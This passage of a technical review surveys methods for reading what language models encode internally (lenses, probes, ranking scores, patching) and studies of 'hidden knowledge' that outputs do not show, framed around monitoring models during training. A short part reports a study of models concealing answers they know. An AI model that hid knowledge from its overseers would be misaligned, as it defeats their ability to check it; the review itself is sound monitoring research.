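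A lens may still work after its model has had some further training. The team fitted one to LLaMA 13B and applied its translation steps to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. This is encouraging for tracking models during fine-tuning, but the result comes from only one pair of models.

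### Probes that score answers

A probe can use labels for truth, so it can look for a correct answer that the output doesn't favor. In Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), *Inside-Out*, the researchers add a candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$, record the activation $h(q,a)$, and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is correct. Its score $S(q,a)$ gives the internal margin:

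$$M = S(q, a_c) - S(q, a_i)$$

They use the probe's probability as the score. For tracking a margin, the value before the final squashing function is more convenient, because probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by only 0.04 as probabilities but by about 1.65 as log-odds. With log-odds the offset $b$ also cancels:

$$M = w \cdot \bigl(h(q,a_c) - h(q,a_i)\bigr)$$

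This margin applies the same weights to two activations, one for each answer, so it measures how the model processes each answer after reading it. The output margin instead compares two sets of weights on a single activation. A model's activations might indicate that "Canberra" is right when someone supplies it, even if the model is unlikely to produce it.

The choice of training examples strongly affects what the probe learns. Wrong answers made up by a researcher will often be implausible, so the probe may learn to detect improbable text. If the model generates all the answers, most of the correct ones will come from questions it can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe may learn to recognize familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues mostly avoid both problems by choosing questions that the model answers correctly, then sampling more freely until it also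 gives a wrong answer to the same question. They did not test how much this helps. For a series of checkpoints, the training set should probably include only questions that the model answers correctly throughout, so that the examples don't change along with the model.

Another design uses separate probes for the true answer and for the answer the model is about to give. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, applied it to three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. They recorded the activation at the equals sign, before the model had written anything, and trained both probes to predict the first digit of the sum. In one version, each probe has a weight vector for every digit and picks the digit with the highest score:

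$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \,(w_i \cdot x)$$

One probe, the truth probe, is trained on the correct digits, and the other on the digits the model produced. If they disagree, the researchers predict an error. But this gives only a yes-or-no result, and the two probes' scores aren't on the same scale, so the difference between them would mean little. To measure how much stronger one answer is than the other, a researcher would do better to compare the truth probe's scores for the correct and incorrect digits.

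Could the truth probe simply be doing the addition? Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both input numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. Probes could predict the sum well only in much deeper layers, which suggests that they were relying on work the model had done. (Control tasks, which give a probe arbitrary labels, are another way to check how much it can learn by itself.)

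Their results also show that whether a probe can decode the digit depends on the probe's form. A linear regression that treated the digit as a number failed at every layer, but a probe that read it as an angle on a circle did well on the same activations. This is because the model seems to arrange digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0.

### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Many questions have more than two plausible answers, and a correct answer can have several wordings. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define a score $K$, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

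$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages this over different wordings of the question. The scorer can be external, using only output probabilities, or internal, such as a probe.

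Here is an invented case with two correct and three incorrect answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The two correct and three incorrect answers form six pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above "Melbourne" and "Perth" but below "Sydney", and ranks "Canberra, ACT" below all three, so $K$ is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe score ranks "Canberra" above all three and "Canberra, ACT" below only "Sydney", so $K$ is 5/6, or 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues call a gap like this hidden knowledge if it holds across a whole dataset.

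Some of the gap might reflect the length of the answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which penalizes longer answers such as "Canberra, ACT." Gekhman and colleagues therefore also test a scorer that corrects for length, and another that uses the probability the model assigns to "correct" when prompted to judge a proposed answer. They report hidden knowledge only if the probe outperforms all of these external scorers.

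In a real example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and $K$ was 3/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, for a $K$ of 1, even though its highest score was only 0.465 and a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

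$K$ resembles AUROC, but it compares answers to the same question. A probe can get a high AUROC over a whole dataset partly by separating easy questions from hard ones, which would not raise $K$.

$K$'s weakness for early warning is that it ignores how far apart the scores are. Sydney's probe score could rise from 0.10 to 0.44 without changing the result of its comparison with "Canberra." But $K$ also stays the same when all the scores are stretched or shifted, so it is easy to compare across checkpoints.

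### Directions and features

A simple way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation of false statements from that of true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The projection $\theta \cdot x$ then gives the position of a new statement along this direction. The length of $\theta$ measures how far apart the two averages are. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer this direction to the weights of a logistic regression for finding how the model represents truth. Logistic regression is fitted to separate the two groups as well as possible. If another property overlaps with truth in the activations, the fitted weights may tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that property.

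A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

For any given activation, most of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero. When a feature is active, the size of its component is $f_i(x)$ times the length of $d_i$. However, the dictionary may have no feature for "Sydney as the capital of Australia." It may only have one for Sydney in general, which would also be active in a text about the opera house.

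Following a feature through training is harder still, because separately trained dictionaries learn partly different features. Crosscoders avoid this problem by fitting one dictionary to several versions of a model. As *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes, the crosscoder combines the versions' activations for the same input into one shared code, but keeps a separate direction for each feature in each version. A researcher can then track how a feature's direction changes from one training task to the next.

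Only the shape of the resulting length curve is meaningful. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to output-layer weights from 32 checkpoints. They point out that doubling a feature's directions at every checkpoint and halving its codes would leave the reconstruction unchanged. A curve can therefore show that a "Sydney" feature doubled in length over training, but not that it is longer than a "Canberra" feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares influence instead, by estimating how much each feature contributes to correct behavior at different pretraining checkpoints.

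### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes something from an activation and measures what happens to the output. Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces the component of an activation along a direction $v$ with its average value. They define the influence of $v$ as the average difference between the output distributions before and after:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\bigr)\bigr]$$

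In this formula, $r(h,v)$ is the altered activation, $f$ computes the output, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They used this measure to check the tuned lens. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to have the most influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The measure counts any change in the output, so it would be better to compare two answers by recording the change in the output margin. If removing a direction lowers Canberra's lead from 1 to 0.2, that direction was contributing 0.8.

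Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2 13B to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run on the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada." The model's answer shifted toward "true" when they patched the city's name, the end of the statement or the final position, where the model gives its answer. They concluded that activations at the end of the statement probably hold information about whether it is true.

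They next tested whether their truth directions influence the model's output by adding a direction to the activations of false statements. Their measure is 0 if this has no effect and 1 if the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. They found the directions using statements about cities and tested them on Spanish translations. The measure was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of means, even though the two probes classified the translations about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2 70B, the values were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58.

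Influence doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, either. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from text that had nothing to do with facts, only likely and unlikely endings. It scored 0.70 in the smaller model, possibly because the true translations were also much more probable as text than the false ones.

### Forced-completion probing

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) combines several of these measurements. The study uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect continuation. One question is whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 meters away. The model processes each question once with the correct continuation, once with the incorrect one, and once alone. At every layer, Marín subtracts the activation for the question alone from the activation for each continuation. The two resulting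 displacement vectors show how each answer moves the model's internal state.

In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the two displacements had nearly the same average length at all depths, but their directions diverged. The cosine similarity between them fell from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers. Comparing only their lengths would have missed most of the difference. Linear probes distinguished correct from incorrect runs with an accuracy that peaked at 0.74 to 0.85 in the middle layers, then fell by 0.07 to 0.12 toward the output.

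Marín also used the logit lens to calculate a commitment ratio, the correct token's share of the probability that the two tokens receive together:

$$\kappa = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c}+e^{z_i}} = \sigma(z_c - z_i)$$

$\kappa$ is the logit-lens margin on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. After the correct continuation, $\kappa$ ended between 0.72 and 0.93. After the incorrect one, it fell as low as 0.08 in three models. At 0.08, the incorrect token is about 11.5 times as probable as the correct one.

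In the incorrect run the models favored the wrong token, so the results don't show that they rejected wrong answers, despite the title. Marín acknowledges that the models may have been conforming to the text in front of them. That explanation is quite plausible because Marín takes the activation at the continuation token itself, where the model is already predicting the token after it. The lens therefore compares how likely the two words are to come next, once one of them has appeared. A tendency to repeat the latest word would raise $\kappa$ in the correct run and lower it in the incorrect one. Marín proposes a third run with an unrelated word to test for conformity, but has not carried it out.

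The patching results don't settle the matter. Marín copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct token's logit came back:

$$e = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{incorrect run}}}{z_{\text{correct run}} - z_{\text{incorrect run}}}$$

If the logit is 2 in the incorrect run, 6 in the correct run and 5 after patching, $e$ is 0.75. In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, no group of layers gave consistent recovery. The cause could be spread over many layers or be in one place that this method misses. A third model showed full recovery at every layer, but Marín traced this result to a fault in the code and excluded it.

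The most useful addition for measuring competition during training would be to apply the lens to the question alone, a simpler measurement that Marín also leaves for later. This would give the margin between the two answers before either had appeared.

### Comparing one checkpoint with the next

Suppose a researcher measures log-odds scores with a probe at four checkpoints, again with invented numbers.

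| Checkpoint | Probe score, Canberra | Probe score, Sydney | Internal margin | Output margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Canberra |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Canberra |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Canberra |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Canberra |

The answer never changes, and $K$ for this pair is 1 throughout. By checkpoint 3, the internal margin has fallen by 60% and the output margin by only 10%. Most of the drop comes from Sydney's score, which rises by 2.1 in total, while Canberra's falls by 0.5. The competing-patterns explanation predicts this pattern, and here the probe would give the earlier warning.

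But if the researcher fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, the shrinking margin might come from the probes, because nothing about the model determines the right scale for a probe's weights. Multiplying a probe's weights and offset by three triples every margin but leaves its accuracy, AUROC and $K$ unchanged.

The fitting procedure can greatly change the size of the margins. Once a logistic regression classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce its loss further by making its weights longer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights then converges, though very slowly. Their length grows without limit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Probes often classify all their training examples correctly because they tend to have more weights than examples. Fitting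 for longer would then give larger margins from the same model. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, which stops the growth, but the final length then depends on the penalty and on the scale of the activations, which also changes as the model trains.

One remedy is to divide the margin by something measured at the same checkpoint. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it moves the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. Similarly, a researcher could divide the Canberra-Sydney margin by the average margin on a fixed set of unrelated questions. If that average is 2.5 at checkpoint 1 and 2.4 at checkpoint 4, the normalized margin falls from 1.2 to about 0.17, so this fact has weakened relative to the others. If the average has instead dropped to 0.33 at checkpoint 4, the normalized margin is still about 1.2, and either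 the probe's scale has changed or the model's knowledge has weakened across all the questions. The ratio can't distinguish these two cases, but checking $K$ on the unrelated questions would help, since a change of scale alone would not change $K$.

Other normalizations have similar limits. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns a probe's raw scores into probabilities. Probabilities are easier to compare, but they also move toward 0.5 when the probe gets worse at separating true from false in general. Lampinen and colleagues divide the variation that a property explains at each point in training by the total variation at the end. This puts the whole curve on one scale, but it can't be calculated until training has finished, so it can't be used for a live alarm. Using one probe for all checkpoints gives a common unit automatically, though the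 probe may become outdated as the activations change.

Interventions avoid the probe's scale if the researcher records their effect on the output margin, which is a log-ratio of two probabilities at every checkpoint. However, the temperature drift that Sumit and colleagues measured enlarges all of a model's output margins together, so the researcher also needs to divide them by an average over the same reference questions.

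## Do models encode correct answers that their outputs do not show?

A developer monitoring training has little reason to probe a model if its output probabilities already reveal everything a probe can read. Studies of finished models disagree about how often the activations contain information that the output probabilities don't. Probes have picked out correct answers to questions about obscure facts even when the output probabilities ranked those answers low. But on yes-or-no questions, most of the probes' apparent advantage disappears when researchers compare them with the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" instead of with its final answer.

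### Facts that models recognize but rarely produce

The most careful case for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman and colleagues. They tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, which asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. (Capitals are easier, since there are only about 200 of them.)

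For each question, they took the model's default answer and sampled 1,000 more. A separate model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand. They then scored all the candidates with a linear probe and with the three external scorers described earlier: raw probability, length-corrected probability and the model's own judgment of the answer.

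The probe had a higher average $K$ (the share of correct-incorrect pairs ranked correctly) than any external scorer in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the best external scorer was 40% in relative terms (equivalent, for example, to a $K$ of 0.70 rather than 0.50). The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Self-judgment was the best external scorer in every combination, and it did especially well for Llama, which could often verify answers it was unlikely to generate.

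On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct wording appeared in the samples and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. In the earlier Volvo B58 bus example, Gemma sampled "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", which was the reference answer and the probe's top choice. Self-judgment gave "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980.

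This knowledge is hard to use because the model rarely generates these answers. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer raised it to 22.3%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0%.

One reason for caution is that these added answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so the two groups might differ in more than correctness. For example, the probe might favor the names of real people over names the model had made up. A good test would be to add decoys that are correct answers to other questions.

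### Decoding the right answer when the model is wrong

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) examined whether models encode more than they express. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-form answers, then trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, the probes' AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on math problems, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best output-based scores. The probes' lead was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 0.83 against 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.95 against 0.89 on math.

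A probe could detect errors even if the model encodes only that it is guessing, and not the right answer. To test for the right answer, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. On questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, this improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. Part of this gain comes from how they sorted the questions, because a majority vote will almost always fail when one wrong answer makes up at least half the samples, and many other ways of choosing would beat it.

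Their probes rarely did better than the output logits when trained on one dataset and tested on another. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions.

Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring two competing answers. They trained one probe to predict the first digit of the true sum and another to predict the first digit that Gemma 2 2B was about to write. They used 800 three-digit additions, balanced so that the model got about half wrong. Both probes were around 90% accurate in the last layers. Even if the probe for the true sum was perfect on the additions the model got right, it must have been right on roughly 80% or more of those the model got wrong. Most of their methods for predicting errors, including checking whether the two probes disagreed, were more than 90% accurate. Detectors trained on bare sums were still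 about 85% accurate on additions inside worked solutions to word problems.

A detector meant to help correct the model flagged 178 steps that were wrong, but the model fixed at most 21 when asked to redo them. A probe may decode an answer that the model still has trouble producing.

Sun and colleagues compared their detectors mainly with guessing, not with output probabilities. If the correct digit was often a close second choice in the output, the small gap between the top two probabilities would also have revealed the competition. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probes add anything for a monitor that can see those probabilities.

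### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) directly compared probes with the model's own answers. They gave a model premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. They built 600 valid conclusions from 30 logical structures, with 20 topics for each structure, and paired each conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually a negation. The labels are exact, and the one-word answers have no writing style for a probe to pick up.

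Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers contained no information about validity. A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure left out of its training data.

This apparently hidden knowledge was already partly visible in the model's output logits. Without any training, the difference between the YES and NO logits separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it never fell below zero, so the model always answered YES.

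For example, suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.1. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. But in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. If the researcher counts an answer as YES only when the margin is above 2.7, five of the six answers are correct.

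Villuri and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the average margin by the standard deviation of the margins:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

For Qwen3-0.6B, the offset was 4.6, meaning the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change. The researchers fitted one number, a new threshold of about 2.93, and tested it on structures left out of the fit. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labeled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

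Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They reduced the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the AUROC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins, without making the model much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The researchers then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The ranking by margin changed much less. A low score on a yes-or-no test may therefore depend more on the prompt than on what the model can distinguish.

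The probe's advantage was smaller in larger models:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, free answer | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's advantage | Accuracy with fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 | 94.2% |

The 8B model's accuracy was lower for a different reason. It wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free answers, a problem that reading its margin directly avoids.

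Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, though they find a small remainder. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong. However, it must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right, since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

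When a model's answers contain no information, comparing the probe with the margin can help explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | About equally low | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

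On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly in the miscalibrated regime, with a small part in the concealed regime. These categories depend on the probe, so "absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing, and a more complex readout might still find something.

A weakness of the logic task is that some invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUROC of 0.817. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. On those items, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

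To rule out plausibility altogether, the researchers built a maze task. The model reads a series of moves by an ant on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", then judges a statement about where the ant ended up. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the statement alone doesn't show whether it is true. A probe given only the statement scored 0.500, exactly chance.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither was much better than chance. This is the absent regime, and it shows that the probe does not produce a strong signal where none exists. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic experiments, and it appeared on a task the model could only partly do.

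Some failures don't fit the three regimes. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked the examples almost perfectly in reverse. A new threshold can't fix that, but a few labeled examples would be enough to show that the sign could be reversed.

### When the written answer gives away the error

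Villuri and colleagues also repeated the more common experiment, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether that conclusion is correct. They compared the probe with ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness.

With labels based on matching keywords, the visible features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe reached 0.856. The researchers then had two stronger language models judge the answers, which cut the share counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these better labels, the visible features of the 4B model's answers scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. The visible features did better because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone can spot without looking at activations.

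Keyword labels can make a probe appear to detect correctness when it only detects particular words. If the label depends partly on which words appear in an answer, any activation that encodes those words will help predict the label. Testing on new structures does not remove this problem, because the labels there have the same flaw.

Probes also had a modest advantage over visible features in two other studies. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) examined written reasoning by models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and reports an AUROC of 0.81 for the probe, against 0.78 and 0.77 for eleven features of the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

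### How far do the results conflict?

The threshold offset explains why a model can answer YES to everything, but it can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because shifting all scores equally does not change $K$. Their self-judgment score is also essentially an output margin, because the model could choose only "correct" or "incorrect". The probe still ranked answers better than this score in all 12 comparisons.

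Villuri and colleagues showed that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits when a model judges short logical arguments, where the prompt contains all the necessary information. That finding does not extend to recalling an obscure author or spouse, because the probe's advantage on that task does not depend on where the threshold is set.

Even so, the self-judgment score may have been weakened by the prompt, which used the letters A and B for "correct" and "incorrect". Letters caused problems in the later study. The letters can't have reversed the ranking generally, since self-judgment was the best external scorer, but YES and NO, or a few worked examples, might have narrowed the gap with the probe. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labeled questions, while the external scorers had no training.

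The probe's advantage at 8B is easy to underestimate because an AUROC of 0.980 leaves little room for improvement. At 0.6B, the margin misranks about 11% of valid-invalid pairs and the probe about 4%, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. At 8B, the probe still reduces errors by about 40%, but this estimate is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from almost zero to 0.019.

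A fairer test uses the same labels to train detectors with and without access to the model's activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first trained an error detector on all the information available from outside the model, including token probabilities, agreement between samples and the text of the answer. Adding activations raised AUROC on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when the detector without activations could also use the full text of the model's response.

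Li and colleagues also asked the models to recall identifiers from security catalogs and tried to detect invented ones. Activations improved AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. We can't conclude much about recall in general from this, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. When they removed the token probabilities and sampling statistics, the apparent contribution of the activations grew but the complete detector got worse, so a large gain from activations can just mean that the output baseline was poor.

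Small test sets can make it hard to detect any advantage of a probe over the model's outputs. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which physics problems would reveal a model's sensitivity to misleading shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy of the outputs, but with only 135 groups of problems, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141.

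Some of the most striking gaps come from comparing a model's activations with its text. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which tested language models with up to 70 billion parameters, a linear model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the written answers did. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) recovered a number's size from activations with an error of about 2.3%, although models make mistakes when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Neither result shows how much of this information was also present in the probabilities behind the written answers.

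*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) presents the same difficulty on yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, a linear readout recovered the answer implied by the text with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the models' own answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time. This gap may reflect real concealment in much larger models than Villuri and colleagues tested, but accuracy alone can't distinguish concealment from an offset, whereas the AUROC of the yes-no margin could.

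### What a probe would add to a monitor

A developer who currently checks only written answers should start with the logits. A checkpoint that answers YES to everything will score 50% on a balanced test, even if its ability to tell right from wrong improves or declines. The AUROC of the margin between the YES and NO logits can track that ability without a probe.

A developer should plot the offset separately over training. If training shifts all the margins toward YES or NO, accuracy may fall sharply even though the ranking stays intact, and a new threshold could recover most of the lost accuracy. Unlike the temperature drift discussed earlier, such a shift can change the model's answers. Dividing the average margin by the standard deviation of the margins removes the effect of temperature, which scales both by the same factor. The developer should also keep the prompt fixed, since a threshold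 fitted to one wording carried over only partly to others.

The version of Qwen3-0.6B without chat training already had an offset of 2.6 and answered YES nearly every time, so chat training did not create the offset. The 4B version without chat training had almost no offset. Villuri and colleagues do not determine how the offset changes during fine-tuning, which is what someone monitoring fine-tuning would most need to know.

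For yes-or-no judgments in models that can do the task well, a probe seems unlikely to add much to these two curves. It is more likely to help with obscure facts, where a correct answer may be too improbable to appear in any sample, and with tasks that a model can only partly do. The result on short maze paths is encouraging because a model losing a skill might pass through a similar state, with the answer partly decodable but barely visible in the margin. However, that result comes from one very small model that had never mastered the task, and a model losing a skill may look quite different.

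Probes might also distinguish knowledge that training has suppressed from knowledge it has removed. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their activations to identify which candidate each model recognized as correct. The method's balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on items the models did not know. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level of unknown items after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. The written answer can be equally wrong in both cases, but suppressed knowledge may be much easier to restore than removed knowledge.

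Any test of a probe during training should therefore give the output measures the same labeled data as the probe. A researcher can use the labeled questions that fit the probe at each checkpoint to also set a threshold for the margin and train a predictor on the output probabilities. The probe is worth the extra effort only if it outperforms that predictor.

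## Does knowledge become readable inside a model before it can be used?

If a probe can find knowledge that a finished model doesn't show, it might also find knowledge earlier in training, before the model can answer with it. This could help catch a growing error before it reaches the answers. In some experiments, information becomes readable long before a model can give it in an answer, but the researchers there already knew what to look for or had put the information in themselves. In the most relevant study of ordinary facts, models could recall the facts before a probe could separate true statements from false ones, or at about the same time.

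### Early studies of training over time

The best-known case of an internal measurement running ahead of test results is grokking. A small network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learned modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. They worked out the finished network's whole algorithm. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, using identities such as

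$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Knowing the parts of the algorithm made it possible to measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. The algorithm grew gradually while test accuracy stayed low. Accuracy jumped only later, during a cleanup phase in which further training removed the memorized answers.

This is a real lead, but it depends on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism found at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody could have used this one as a warning during the original run. A developer worried about damage is in a slightly better position, because a healthy model already exists and the developer can study in advance how it reaches correct answers. The developer can't do the same for an incorrect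 answer that has not formed yet.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes an explanation of grokking in which a memorizing mechanism competes with a generalizing one. The explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking," in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing. So either mechanism can win, at least on small tasks.

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model that fills in missing words, and tested about 62 checkpoints from throughout training. Linear classifiers on the model's activations made 97% of their total improvement on grammar within the first 20% of training. Performance on most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach the same share of its total improvement.

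The tests of facts checked which word the model put in a blank, so they don't show whether a probe could have read the facts earlier. The team used both probes and output tests only for grammar. The model took 36% of training to reach the same mark on the output tests, which checked whether it preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. But these tests covered different points of grammar from the probes, and the model learned some of them, such as subject-verb agreement, at least as fast. The team also tried more complex probes, but in some cases these scored close to the maximum even on an untrained model, so their training curves would have been nearly flat whatever the model was learning.

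### Memorizing facts before separating true from false

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked why a model that only has to predict text would form a truth direction. They suggest that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the next one better.

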